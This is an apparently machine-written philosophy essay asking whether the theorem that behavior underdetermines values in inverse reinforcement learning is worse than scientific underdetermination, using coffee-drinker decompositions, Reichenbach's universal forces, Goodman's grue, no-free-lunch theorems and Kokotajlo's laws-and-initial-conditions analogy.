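# Whether the underdetermination of values by behavior is worse than ordinary scientific underdetermination

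## The theorem and the kinds of scientific underdetermination

The underdetermination of values by behavior is the thesis that even a complete record of an agent's behavior does not settle what the agent wants. Philosophers of science call a theory underdetermined when the evidence also fits other theories, and they have debated since the early twentieth century how far this limits scientific knowledge. The exact form of the thesis about values is much more recent and comes from machine learning, where researchers write programs that infer a person's preferences from their choices, a task called inverse reinforcement learning. Economists also infer what people want from what they choose, and call this revealed preference.

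Inferring what people want from what they do requires an assumption about how wanting leads to acting. The usual assumption is that people choose what best satisfies their preferences, perhaps with some random error. But psychologists have collected a great deal of evidence that the errors are not random. People underestimate how long their projects will take, forget things, and change what they will pay for a product after looking at the last digits of their social security number. An observer who accepts this evidence has to use behavior alone to infer both what a person wants and how well the person pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone never determines these two unknowns.

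People disagree about how serious this problem is. Some hold that it is the same problem of induction that David Hume raised in the eighteenth century: every inference from evidence, including inference about values, needs some assumption that the evidence does not supply. Others hold that inference about values is worse off than science, because new observations in physics favor some theories over others, whereas no observation of behavior ever favors the right account of a person's values over certain wrong ones. Judging between these views requires stating the theorem exactly and distinguishing the different situations that "underdetermination" covers in science.

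### The setting and Theorem 1

Armstrong and Mindermann place a person in an environment with states, a finite set of actions, and a rule for which state follows each action. A policy, π, specifies what the person does in every state, including states that never arise. A reward function, R, represents the person's values by scoring each action in each state, here with a number between −1 and 1. A planner, p, is a rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it represents the person's rationality and all their biases. When p(R) = π, the pair (p, R) is a decomposition of the policy.

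The planner, the least familiar of these objects, must assign a policy to every possible reward function, including all those the person does not have. It therefore specifies what she would do for anything she might want. Her actual behavior is only one of these policies, and we can't tell from the behavior which reward function it is paired with.

In this setting, policies are deterministic and the choice of action depends only on the current state. Neither simplification matters much, since a state can contain the whole history up to that point, and a deterministic policy can imitate chance. A larger idealization is that the observer already knows the environment and the entire policy, and so can predict every action and has nothing more to learn by watching. Real observers see a small sample of what people do. This idealization makes a negative result stronger, because a shortage of observations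 can't explain the failure.

Theorem 1 has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce at all, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

The proof takes two lines. For part 1, let p be the planner that outputs π for every reward function, including R. For part 2, "p can produce π" means that p outputs π for some reward function, so let R be that function.

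Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call this proof trivial. It implies that a person's policy rules out some planners but no reward functions. If she ever goes without espresso, her planner can't be one that leads to espresso in every situation. But any reward function fits her behavior if the observer is free to choose a planner to match.

### One coffee drinker, four decompositions

Suppose a person drinks coffee every morning and never in the evening. There are two states, morning and evening, and two actions, drinking coffee and not drinking it. Each of the decompositions below yields exactly this policy.

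| Decomposition | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: she always does what she wants | 1 for coffee in the morning, 1 for no coffee in the evening, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the highest score |
| Fully anti-rational: she always does the opposite of what she wants | −1 for coffee in the morning, −1 for no coffee in the evening, 0 for anything else | Take the action with the lowest score |
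| Indifferent: she wants nothing and follows a routine | 0 for everything | Coffee in the morning, none in the evening, whatever the scores |
| Weak-willed: she wants to give up coffee | 1 for no coffee at either hour, 0 for coffee | Coffee in the morning whatever the scores; the highest score in the evening |

In the anti-rational row, the planner picks the action with the lowest score. In the morning, coffee scores −1 and abstaining scores 0, so it picks coffee. In the evening, abstaining scores −1 and coffee scores 0, so it abstains.

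The rational, anti-rational and indifferent decompositions are degenerate, meaning that anyone can build them directly from the policy. Building the rational one requires writing down what the person does, awarding a point for doing it, and adding a planner that collects points. This takes no knowledge of coffee, habit or temptation, and it works equally well for any person, or even a thermostat. In an online talk on the same result, Armstrong described the three decompositions as the theories that humans are fully rational, that they are fully anti-rational, and that they have flat preferences.

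The weak-willed decomposition is different. Suppose that the coffee drinker, her friends and her doctor would all settle on it after careful thought. Then it is the intended decomposition, the one that matches considered human judgment about what she wants and where she errs. Writing it down requires knowing that she is weak-willed in the morning and self-controlled in the evening, and the policy does not contain that information. From exactly the same behavior, a different circle of friends might conclude that she loves coffee at any hour and gives it up in the evening because of an exaggerated fear of lying awake.

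Reversing both the planner and the reward function of any decomposition also leaves the policy unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that −p(R) = p(−R). The two reversals therefore cancel, since −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Applying them to the intended decomposition gives the sign-flipped decomposition. In the coffee drinker's case, she now wants coffee at all hours, so abstaining scores −1 and coffee 0. In the morning she still drinks coffee whatever the scores. In the evening her planner seeks the lowest score, so she abstains. This account, in which she loves coffee but thwarts herself every evening, fits her behavior as well as the intended one, in which she wants to abstain but gives in every morning.

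The decompositions all predict the same coffee drinking, but a friend who wants to help her would act differently depending on which one they believed. A friend who believed the rational decomposition would make her coffee in the morning and not at night. One who believed the anti-rational decomposition would hide the coffee in the morning and serve it in the evening. On the indifferent decomposition, there is nothing the friend could do to help, and on the weak-willed one, the kindest thing would be to remove all the coffee from the kitchen.

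The theorem applies equally to every candidate reward function, as we can see by counting planners in a small case. Suppose every score is either 0 or 1. Two actions at two hours make four scores, so there are 16 possible reward functions, and there are four possible policies. A planner assigns one of the four policies to each of the 16 reward functions, so there are 4¹⁶ planners, about 4.3 billion. For each reward function, exactly a quarter of these planners, about 1.07 billion, produce the coffee drinker's policy, so no reward function is supported by more planners than any other.

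That count includes planners that nobody would recognize as a way of pursuing anything. After Armstrong's talk, the AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that preferences in this formalism can be anything that affects a decision in any way. The ordinary notion is richer, because someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that a richer notion is necessary. He replied that extra structure of the kind he had used in the talk removes a huge number of possibilities but still leaves far too many.

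The coffee example suggests one reason why Filan's condition is hard to apply. Applied strictly to each hour of the day, it excludes the indifferent and anti-rational decompositions, but it also excludes the weak-willed one, because the drinker's morning cup does not depend on what she wants. To keep the weak-willed decomposition, the condition has to allow exceptions, and someone has to decide which failures to act on a preference are lapses that people really have. That decision is a normative assumption, meaning one about what counts as a value or a mistake that observation alone does not supply.

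### Three gaps between evidence and theory in science

*Underdetermination in Science*, a survey chapter written for use in ethics, calls the philosophical literature on scientific underdetermination "a mixed bag of ideas". A shopping puzzle from *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, the philosopher Kyle Stanford's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates what these ideas have in common. If someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, she cannot have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. The evidence here rules out some answers and leaves others possible, whereas a policy does not rule out any reward functions. The scientific cases differ in why the remaining answers can't be ruled out.

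Sometimes the data fail to decide between two theories only because nobody has made the right measurement yet. Suppose a measurement at x = 0 gives 0 and a measurement at x = 1 gives 1. The line y = x and the parabola y = x² both pass through these points. A third measurement at x = 2 can decide between them, since the line has the value 2 there and the parabola has the value 4. If the result is 4, infinitely many other curves still fit the data, because each new point rules out infinitely many curves but also leaves infinitely many. But any two different curves differ somewhere, and someone with an instrument can measure there.

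The contest between the particle and wave theories of light was of this kind for a long time. Tulodziecki (2025), in *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, credits the white spot experiment with breaking the tie: a bright spot appears in the middle of a round object's shadow, as the wave theory predicts. Philosophers call such cases transient. Stanford argues that they also recur. As mechanics moved from Aristotle to Descartes to Newton to today's theories, the evidence for each accepted theory also supported a successor that nobody had yet thought of. That is a reason to be modest about present theories but not to stop measuring, since measurement is how the successors came to be accepted.

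Another kind of underdetermination arises when a prediction fails, because the failure alone does not show which of the assumptions behind the prediction is false. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was not following the orbit they had calculated from Newton's laws. Their calculation also relied on the auxiliary assumption that there were only seven planets. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws, gave up that assumption, and calculated where an eighth planet would have to be. Johann Galle found Neptune in 1846. In 1859 Le Verrier tried to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun, which astronomers called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, but it does not exist. In this case Newton's theory was wrong, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit without a new planet.

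The French physicist Pierre Duhem concluded that an experiment tests a whole group of hypotheses at once. When a prediction fails, physicists learn that something in the group is false, but not what. Duhem trusted their "good sense" to find the false hypothesis eventually, though he admitted that good sense does not compel anyone as logic does. W. V. O. Quine extended the point from physics to all belief. He wrote that a person could keep any statement "come what may" by changing enough of the others, if necessary by pleading hallucination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Larry Laudan replied that this shows what people can bring themselves to believe, not that every such belief is equally reasonable. The encyclopedia argues that this reply is less decisive than it looks, because on Quine's view the standards of reasonable belief are themselves among the beliefs open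 to revision.

Values and planners have a similar relation. If the coffee drinker abstains in the evening, that counts against the hypothesis that she wants coffee at all hours only if we also assume that she acts on what she wants. The assumed planner plays the role that the assumed number of planets played for Uranus, and an observer can always protect a favorite hypothesis about her wants by adjusting the planner. But Neptune could be checked independently of the orbit it had been invented to explain, because Galle could point a telescope at a patch of sky and find it or fail to find it. A planner in the setting of Theorem 1 cannot be checked independently, because it has no observable consequences except the policy itself.

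The last and deepest gap arises when two theories are empirically equivalent, meaning that they make the same predictions about every possible observation. No further measurement can then decide between them, even in principle. In an example Bas van Fraassen made well known, Newton's mechanics predicts the same observations whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity.

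Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of physics, gave the example closest to the coffee drinker. He started from Henri Poincaré's idea of a flat disc, hot in the middle and cold at the rim, with rulers that shrink as they cool. Surveyors on the disc would need more and more ruler lengths toward the rim, and would conclude that they lived on a curved surface where Euclid's geometry fails. They could find their mistake by using an insulated ruler, or rulers of different materials that shrink by different amounts. Reichenbach replaced the heat with a "universal force" that distorts every body in the same way, whatever its material, and that no insulation can block, so comparing rulers could never reveal it.

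In the simplest case, a surveyor finds that a rod fits ten times between two posts. The rod may be one meter long and the posts ten meters apart, or the posts may be five meters apart and a universal force may have shrunk the rod to half a meter, along with the surveyor and everything else there. She would count ten in both cases. Her measurement tests geometry and forces only in combination, so a change in one can always compensate for a change in the other. Reichenbach's solution was to set the universal forces to zero by definition, after which measurement can determine the geometry. A planner and a reward function combine in the same way to produce a policy.

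Physicists and philosophers have since found that Reichenbach's freedom is much narrower than he thought. Weatherall and Manchak, in *The Geometry of Conventionality* (2013), argue that his universal force is not a force in any precise sense, and they prove that a kind of free choice available in classical spacetimes is unavailable in relativistic ones. Roberts (2025), in *The conventionality of geometry is merely incomplete*, explains why the universal force fails to qualify. Reichenbach defined it as the difference between two metrics, which are the mathematical objects that fix distances and durations. This difference is symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when its two indices are exchanged, but a force that obeys Newton's second law has to be antisymmetric, meaning that the exchange reverses its sign.

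Roberts then proves a stronger result. An ordinary force can reproduce, under an alternative metric, all the paths that bodies follow freely under the original one only if the force is zero and both metrics have the same free paths. Some conventionalists reply that the extra item could be some other sort of field rather than a force. Roberts answers that one can always change the meaning of a word, but that we learn nothing about geometry by doing so. Acuña, in *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, regards the whole Poincaré–Reichenbach argument as artificial and harmless.

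These criticisms bear on the comparison with values because they all restrict what can compensate. Physics has a settled notion of force, tied to mass, acceleration and much else, and most of the compensating forces do not qualify as forces under it. Theorem 1 places no such restriction on planners and allows any function from reward functions to policies. Anyone who thinks the theorem overstates the problem has to find a restriction on planners that corresponds to Newton's second law and explain where it comes from.

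### Odds and evidence

The argument over whether the theorem is "worse" turns on whether evidence can shift belief between rivals, and there is a standard way to measure that. The prior odds of two hypotheses are their relative probability before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are their relative probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable one hypothesis makes the observation than the other does. Bayes's theorem connects them:

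posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the coffee drinker has coffee every morning, but her neighbor starts out thinking it eight times as likely that she tosses a coin each morning and has coffee only on heads. His prior odds for the habit are 1 to 8. Each morning he sees her with a cup, the likelihood ratio is 2 in favor of the habit, because the habit makes the cup certain and the coin gives it a probability of one half. After five such mornings in a row, the combined likelihood ratio is 32, so the posterior odds are 32 to 8, or 4 to 1 in favor of the habit.

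An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 favors neither hypothesis, so it leaves their odds unchanged. The two surveying hypotheses, a long rod with distant posts and a short rod with near ones, have a likelihood ratio of 1 for every measurement the surveyor could make. The same is true of any two decompositions of one policy, because each gives every action in the policy a probability of 1. If one neighbor starts out thinking weak will ten times as likely as anti-rationality, and another starts with the opposite odds, forty years of watching her from the window will teach them both a good deal about when she drinks coffee but won't change either neighbor's odds.

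### What "worse" would mean

Armstrong and Mindermann describe the ambiguity that arises when an agent's rationality is unknown as worse than two familiar ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but they do not compare it with underdetermination in science. The first familiar ambiguity is that adding a constant to every score a reward function assigns, or multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, does not change the best behavior. This is harmless because the ranking of actions does not change either. The second is that many quite different reward functions can recommend the same behavior in a single environment. An observer can resolve this by watching an optimal agent in a wide enough range of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the ambiguity from unknown rationality worse because watching the agent in many tasks does not necessarily remove it, and because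 the loss from acting on the wrong answer can be almost arbitrarily large.

Applied to science, the charge could mean that data never resolve the matter. That would distinguish the theorem from the two curves and from Uranus, but not from Reichenbach's geometry. Whether data can ever resolve the matter also depends on which observations count as possible, since theories are equivalent only relative to a class of possible observations. Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that scientists keep enlarging that class with new instruments and background theories, so two theories that are equivalent today may not be tomorrow. Tulodziecki doubts the line between temporary and permanent cases for the opposite reason, that a determined defender can prolong a temporary tie indefinitely by adjusting auxiliary assumptions after each new result. For the theorem, the relevant class is what the person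 does. A critic may say that this class excludes brains, for instance, which nobody has finished examining, and that the coffee drinker is therefore another case of evidence not yet gathered.

The charge could also mean that simplicity does not help. When theories are equivalent, scientists often choose the simpler one, and Michael Friedman argued for the standard geometry of spacetime on this ground. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, favors other decompositions over the intended one.

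"Worse" could also mean that mistakes do more harm. A person who wrongly believes that Newton's universe is at rest suffers little for it. According to the encyclopedia, most of what such a person believes would still be true, and the claim about absolute rest can simply be dropped. But someone who acts on the sign-flipped decomposition brings coffee every evening to a person who is trying to give it up. Armstrong and Mindermann measure such harm by regret, the gap between the best result achievable under a given reward function and the result actually achieved. They use a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy a machine follows on a person's behalf, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. The person's behavior can't rule out that reward function, because it rules out none.

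A case can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. No measurement can detect universal forces, but we can simply stipulate that there are none. A third reading can settle the choice between two curves that fit the first two, but a wrong guess before then can be ruinous for an engineer. The question about values therefore has two parts. The first is what kind of gap lies between a policy and its decompositions: evidence not yet gathered, uncertainty about whether a hypothesis or its auxiliary assumptions are at fault, permanent empirical equivalence, or none of these. The second is whether, if the gap is worse than what scientists ordinarily face, this is because no data can close it, because simplicity can't close it either, or because mistakes do more harm.

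## The view that it is the problem of induction again

People who see Theorem 1 as another case of the problem of induction compare it to physics. Physicists have never derived their assumptions from observation alone, and nobody concludes that physics is impossible. By the same reasoning, Theorem 1 shows that learning a person's values requires assumptions, but not that the attempt must fail.

### Bread and emeralds

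Hume set out the problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739. Bread has nourished us so far, so we expect the next loaf to nourish us too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* begins its reconstruction with the principle behind this expectation, that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Hume considered two ways of arguing for the principle. A proof by pure reasoning would have to show that denying it is contradictory, but we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change tomorrow. An argument from experience would rely on the fact that the principle has held so far, but the step from "so far" to "tomorrow" assumes the principle itself.

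Hume accepted that people make such inferences and do well by them. He attributed the inferences to custom, a kind of instinct. After seeing flame and heat together often enough, we cannot help expecting heat from the next flame. Armstrong explains everyday knowledge of other people in much the same way, with an instinct supplying an assumption that observation does not. He accepts that it is usually obvious what other people want, but he thinks this is because evolution has given all humans very similar assumptions about one another's wants and failings.

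In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that Hume's principle would not be enough even if someone could prove it. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2100, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Suppose miners have dug up a thousand emeralds and found them all green. All thousand are also grue. If all emeralds are green, the first one dug up in 2100 will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Both predictions extend a pattern that has held without exception, and the likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses has been 1 for every emerald so far.

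Goodman argued that whether the definition of "grue" has to mention a date depends on which words a person starts with, so the date is no reason to dismiss the word as artificial. Suppose "bleen" applies to blue things observed before 2100 and green things not observed by then. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and otherwise bleen", and would think "green" was the artificial word. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) draws the general lesson that people choose the respects in which the future is to resemble the past before they begin any induction, and that induction cannot justify the choice.

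The sign-flipped decomposition resembles "all emeralds are grue" in that both look contrived to us and both fit every observation so far. But somebody can test the grue hypothesis in 2100 by looking at a new emerald. Although Goodman could bring the problem back by moving the date to 2200, each particular rival to "green" can eventually be tested this way. No future behavior by the coffee drinker could distinguish the sign-flipped decomposition from the original.

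### Oatmeal and the no-free-lunch theorems

Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call Theorem 1 a "No Free Lunch result", after a family of theorems that the computer scientist David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. Many readers regard those theorems as a mathematical form of Hume's argument. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of someone who receives a bowl of oatmeal every morning and has to predict, from the previous mornings alone, whether it will be tasty. Over three mornings there are 2³ = 8 possible histories. A prediction method must specify one guess for the first morning, two for the second (one for each way the first can turn out), and four for the third (one for each way the first two can turn out). That makes seven guesses, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods.

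Each of these methods predicts all three mornings correctly in one history, two mornings in three histories, one morning in another three, and none in the last. If the eight histories are equally likely, every method is right half the time on average, including the one that always predicts the opposite of what has happened so far.

In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar result about search. Suppose a method looks for the lowest cost among a finite number of points and never visits the same point twice. Let f be the rule that gives each point its cost, and let d be the list of costs that the method finds in its first m steps. Then for any two search methods a₁ and a₂,

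Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

where the sums run over all possible cost rules. If all the rules are equally likely, the two methods have the same chance of finding any given list of costs, so neither can expect to do better than the other.

Wolpert took his results to mean that all learning methods are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, in which a researcher tests several models on data held back from training and keeps the best, would then be no better on average than keeping the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this reading. Treating the eight breakfast histories as equally likely assumes that a fair coin decides each morning's taste, independently of every other morning. On that assumption the past contains no information about the future, so no method can learn from it. They argue that nothing justifies this assumption and that making it is in effect assuming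 that learning is impossible. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) mentions a common practical version of this complaint, that real data are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so the theorem has little bearing on real machine learning.

Treating all histories as equally likely is also an assumption. Two people can see the same breakfasts, both treat all histories as equally likely, and still disagree about tomorrow's oatmeal, only because they divide up the possibilities differently. Someone who sorts oatmeal into tasty and not tasty gives tomorrow's bowl a one-half chance of being tasty, while someone who sorts it into tasty, bland and burnt gives it a one-third chance.

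A weaker claim survives this criticism. Any method that draws conclusions from data alone has an inductive bias, meaning that it suits some possible worlds and not others. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves a version of this by counting. Suppose that oatmeal can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl, and that the kind determines whether a bowl is tasty. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign tastiness to the eight kinds. After someone has tried six kinds, four assignments remain, and each untried kind is tasty in exactly two of them. In general, with n inputs, m of them observed, and k possible labels, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions remain, and they divide equally among the k labels at every unobserved input.

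For every reward function, the same number of planners produces the coffee drinker's complete policy. If a neighbor treats all the planners as equally likely, seeing that policy leaves each reward function exactly as probable as it was before, just as six bowls of oatmeal leave the seventh at even odds. Most people would say the mistake in the oatmeal case was to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, not that nobody can learn what oatmeal tastes like. A critic of Theorem 1 can likewise say that it is a mistake to treat all the planners as equally likely.

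In both examples an assumption breaks the tie. If a taster believes that smell alone determines taste, he can infer from six bowls how the other two taste. Suppose a neighbor has no idea whether the coffee drinker wants her morning coffee, but believes people are nine times as likely to do what they want as to do the opposite. Once he sees her with a cup, he will think it nine times as likely that she wants the coffee as that she wants to avoid it.

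Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard learning methods explicitly require such an assumption. These methods take data and a model, which is a set of hypotheses the user is prepared to consider. The guarantee is that, given enough data, the method will probably do about as well as the best hypothesis in the set. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) calls this a model-relative justification and denies that any model has an absolute one. Inverse reinforcement learning fits this description well, since researchers supply both a record of behavior and a model of how people choose. On the induction view, Theorem 1 describes what happens when they leave out the model, and nobody should expect the method to work without it.

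The model usually comes from what people already believe about the subject. Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* adapts an example from the philosopher John Norton. Suppose a chemist believes that every crystalline substance has a single characteristic form. She can then examine one sample of a salt and infer the form of every other sample. Her assumption concerns crystals rather than the uniformity of nature in general, and she may have good evidence for it. Neither she nor anyone else can give a justification that would satisfy Hume.

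Sterkenburg uses this example against Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan, who argue that moral and political values have to enter into machine learning because data never settle a conclusion by themselves. He agrees that such values enter in practice, but denies that the lack of a solution to Hume's problem makes them necessary, since an engineer can also supplement the data with beliefs about the subject. Armstrong and Mindermann say that inferring preferences takes normative assumptions, and a critic can similarly ask why factual assumptions from psychology would not do.

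This reply works only if an assumption about planners is like the chemist's belief about crystals. Psychologists can check whether people offer more for a product after looking at the last digits of their social security number. They can't check in the same way whether the higher offer is a mistake or whether these people like to pay according to their number. The second explanation is absurd, but we know that from our understanding of people, not from their offers.

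*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that Hume's problem of induction is still unsolved. Machine learning has achieved a great deal anyway, and someone who wants to learn people's values may hope to succeed in the same way.

### The cooperative aliens

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, gave a reason for this hope in an online discussion in 2016. Another participant had objected that inferring people's goals would require a model of human irrationality, and therefore a great deal of psychological research. Kosoy replied that if someone could specify what would count as success in this research, a machine could do the research.

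She then asked the others to imagine the Zerg, an intelligent alien species with values and cognitive biases unlike ours. The Zerg cooperate fully with anyone who wants to understand them, and thousands of brilliant people study them for many generations. Kosoy thought these people would probably come to understand the aliens' values satisfactorily, and could then repeat the work with a second species and a third. By then the project would look much like the study of nature. The discovery of the laws of nature already has a formal model, Solomonoff induction, which predicts data using every program that could have produced them and gives more weight to shorter programs. Kosoy concluded that it should be possible to formally specify the discovery of values too.

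The argument depends on the claim that the investigators would succeed. Kosoy defended this claim by arguing that if they could not succeed even in principle, no one but the aliens could know the aliens' values. It would then be hard to see how one human could know another's values, even approximately. Kosoy compared this possibility to the idea that you are the only conscious person, which is difficult to refute but deserves a very low prior probability.

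This is persuasive because everyone has done something similar on a small scale. People move abroad, marry into unfamiliar families, and learn what the people around them care about. But they do it with the assumptions that Armstrong attributes to evolution, and Kosoy's investigators would bring the same assumptions to creatures that evolution had shaped differently. The participant who had raised the matter of psychology had also pointed out that nothing in the world corrects a mistaken account of someone's values. Investigators learn that they were wrong if they predict that an alien will turn left and it turns right. But they may go on predicting its turns perfectly while mistaking a lapse for something the alien wanted. Physicists who studied nature for generations would have accurate eclipse predictions and working bridges as evidence for their theories. The alien investigators could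 all be satisfied with their account, and we could not tell from that whether it was right.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found the comparison with Solomonoff induction strange for a related reason. He took it for granted that the machine would be extremely good at inference, and was asking which problem to give it. Solomonoff induction has a definite target, the next piece of data, but nobody had specified such a target for values. Kosoy answered that she had meant the analogy more generally. Inferring physical law was once a vague, intuitive process, until Solomonoff gave it a rigorous model, and she expected someone to do the same for values. She admitted that even Solomonoff induction is not perfectly definite, because it depends on the choice of programming language. But she said that all choices that are not contrived give similar results, and she expected the same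 of definitions of values.

Goodman's speakers of "grue" and "bleen" would disagree with us about which choices are contrived. Such disagreement matters little for Solomonoff induction in the long run, because two predictors that start with different programming languages come to agree as the data accumulate. Kosoy expected a comparable result for definitions of values but did not have one. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* argues that statisticians who formalize a disputed choice only move it to a higher level, and a formal definition of "what the aliens value" could do the same.

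### Laws and initial conditions

Kosoy relied on a general resemblance between learning values and learning laws. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo made the comparison more specific. A planner p and a reward function R produce a policy π, written p(R) = π. Similarly, the laws of physics L and the initial conditions C produce the whole sequence of events E, written L(C) = E. Kokotajlo argued that anyone who accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning about the first equation should accept the same reasoning about the second.

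Suppose the whole history of a small universe is a ball falling from a tower. After 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds it has fallen 0, 5, 20 and 45 meters. Each decomposition of the coffee drinker's policy then has a counterpart in physics.

| | The coffee drinker | The falling ball |
|---|---|---|
| Intended account | She wants to give up coffee but is weak-willed in the morning | The ball starts at rest at the top and gains 10 meters per second of speed every second |
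| The rule does all the work | She wants nothing, and her planner is a coffee routine | The start is empty, and the laws state that a ball will then be at 0, 5, 20 and 45 meters |
| The input does all the work | She wants to do exactly what she does, and her planner collects the points | The start already contains the full list of positions, and the laws leave it as it is |
| Two reversals cancel out | She wants coffee at all hours but thwarts herself every evening | The ball starts at the foot of the tower, and the laws turn every start upside down before gravity acts |

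Kokotajlo described the case where the initial conditions are empty and the case where they already contain everything. His only remark about reversals was that in any subject, some simple, bizarre operation will invert the parts of a theory in a way that cancels out. The upside-down tower is one example. Theorem 1 also has a counterpart here, since for any initial conditions and any history, some set of laws produces that history from those conditions, namely the laws that produce it from any conditions at all.

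Armstrong and Mindermann argued against simplicity on the grounds that the degenerate decompositions are almost as simple as the simplest way of producing the policy, while the intended one is probably considerably more complex. Kokotajlo found three reasons in their paper for the second claim: the intended decomposition is very complicated, it contains information that the policy does not, and philosophers and economists have tried for years to write it down and failed.

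Kokotajlo replied that physicists are in the same position. The laws and initial conditions of the universe are complicated. They contain information that the sequence of events alone does not, such as what would have happened if the initial conditions had been different. And physicists have not yet found a combination that accounts for everything they have observed. If these were good reasons to think that simplicity can't lead us to a person's values, they would be equally good reasons to think that it can't lead us to the laws of nature. Kokotajlo allowed that simplicity might indeed fail to lead us to the laws of nature, but he predicted that few philosophers of science would accept this on such grounds. He suspected that the argument's conclusion was right and that simplicity is insufficient for inferring preferences, but said that nobody had yet ruled out that the intended decomposition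 is the simplest.

Armstrong drew the opposite lesson from the same comparison. He thought that simplicity works in physics but can't distinguish a decomposition from its sign-flipped version, so values must be a different kind of subject. Kokotajlo thought that an argument that would make simplicity useless everywhere had to contain a mistake. Both already believed that physics works, so repeating it could not settle their disagreement. Armstrong needed to identify a difference between the two columns of the table.

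### When the physicists would be finished

He proposed that the two kinds of investigator are trying to find out different things. Physicists, he wrote, want to predict what happens, and also what would happen in circumstances that never arise. The equivalent in studying a person is working out the person's policy. Dividing that policy into preferences and rationality is a separate step, and physicists do nothing like it. With unlimited data and reasoning power, physicists would finish their work, but people trying to learn someone's values would have the complete policy and still have to decide how to divide it.

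Another participant said that we mostly want E from L(C) = E, but want R from p(R) = π. Nobody is trying to predict the universe better than the universe itself, so laws with empty initial conditions are harmless if they give the right events. But we do want to help people reach their goals more reliably than they manage on their own, which requires knowing those goals. If we only wanted to imitate the coffee drinker, any of the decompositions of her behavior would do.

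One of Kokotajlo's two replies was that real scientists have seen only part of the history, so degenerate laws might agree with every event up to some date and go badly wrong afterwards. This is true, but it is Goodman's problem. It doesn't put physics in the position of someone who already has the complete policy, because observations from that date on would show that the degenerate laws are wrong.

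His other reply was more powerful. Scientists want to know what will happen and also what would have happened if things had been different. He argued that to answer the second kind of question, they need the right division into laws and conditions. Suppose they adopt the theory that the start was empty and that the laws state exactly which events occur, and they want to know whether any missiles would have flown if we had posted the nuclear launch codes on the Internet. They change the conditions, keep the laws, and work out what follows. Because these laws produce the same history from any start, they get the actual history again, in which no missiles fly, and the theory therefore implies that posting the codes would have been safe.

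The falling ball gives the same result in numbers. If somebody had thrown the ball downward at 10 meters per second, it would have fallen 15 meters in the first second according to the intended account, but only 5 meters, however hard anyone threw it, according to the laws that simply list its positions. The record of events does not settle which answer is right. That depends on the division into laws and conditions, and a wrong answer to a question like this could be catastrophic. If the example holds up, physicists with a complete record would still have something to find out.

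One participant suggested that physicists could answer such questions by experiment, for example by throwing another ball. Kokotajlo objected that an experiment only adds to the one history that actually occurs and doesn't show what would have happened to the first ball. Strictly speaking he was right, but inferring from the second ball to the first is the same step as Hume's inference from one loaf of bread to another, and physicists routinely make it.

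Another reply was that scientists can answer questions about launch codes without dividing anything. They could take a sequence predictor such as Solomonoff induction, give it all the data so far, add a video of someone posting the codes, and see what it predicts next. However, what usually follows an event can differ from what would follow if someone intervened to bring it about. A storm is likely when a barometer falls, but pushing the needle down will not cause one. A predictor whose data included no tampered barometers might get this wrong. Still, the data would include many cases of people interfering with things, and a good enough predictor could learn from them what interference does.

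The launch-codes example also has a weakness that does not depend on how well any predictor works. Armstrong and Mindermann grant their observer the complete policy, which covers situations that never arise. The counterpart in physics is a table of every possible state of the world and what would follow from it, rather than a record of what happened. A physicist with such a table could look up the state in which the launch codes are on the Internet and read off the result. A neighbor with the coffee drinker's complete policy can likewise look up what she would do if the price of coffee doubled or the café closed, but not whether closing the café would do her any good. Kokotajlo showed that a bare history leaves out something scientists need. The observer with the complete policy already has the equivalent information about a person, and still doesn't know what she wants.

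Even a physicist with the complete table would have some questions left. One participant gave the example of quantum mechanics, where several accounts of the apparent randomness in nature lead to the same predictions. He was willing to accept this in physics, but not in our knowledge of what people prefer. On this point, the evidence leaves the question open in both subjects, but more depends on the answer when the question is what people prefer.

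### Many states and one reward function

Much of Kokotajlo's analogy survives these objections. Physics also has degenerate theories, and physicists exclude them only by assuming something that no observation proves. So the existence of degenerate decompositions can't by itself make values a worse case. His claim that scientists also need the right division holds for anyone who knows only the actual history, but not for someone who knows as much about the world as Armstrong's observer knows about a person.

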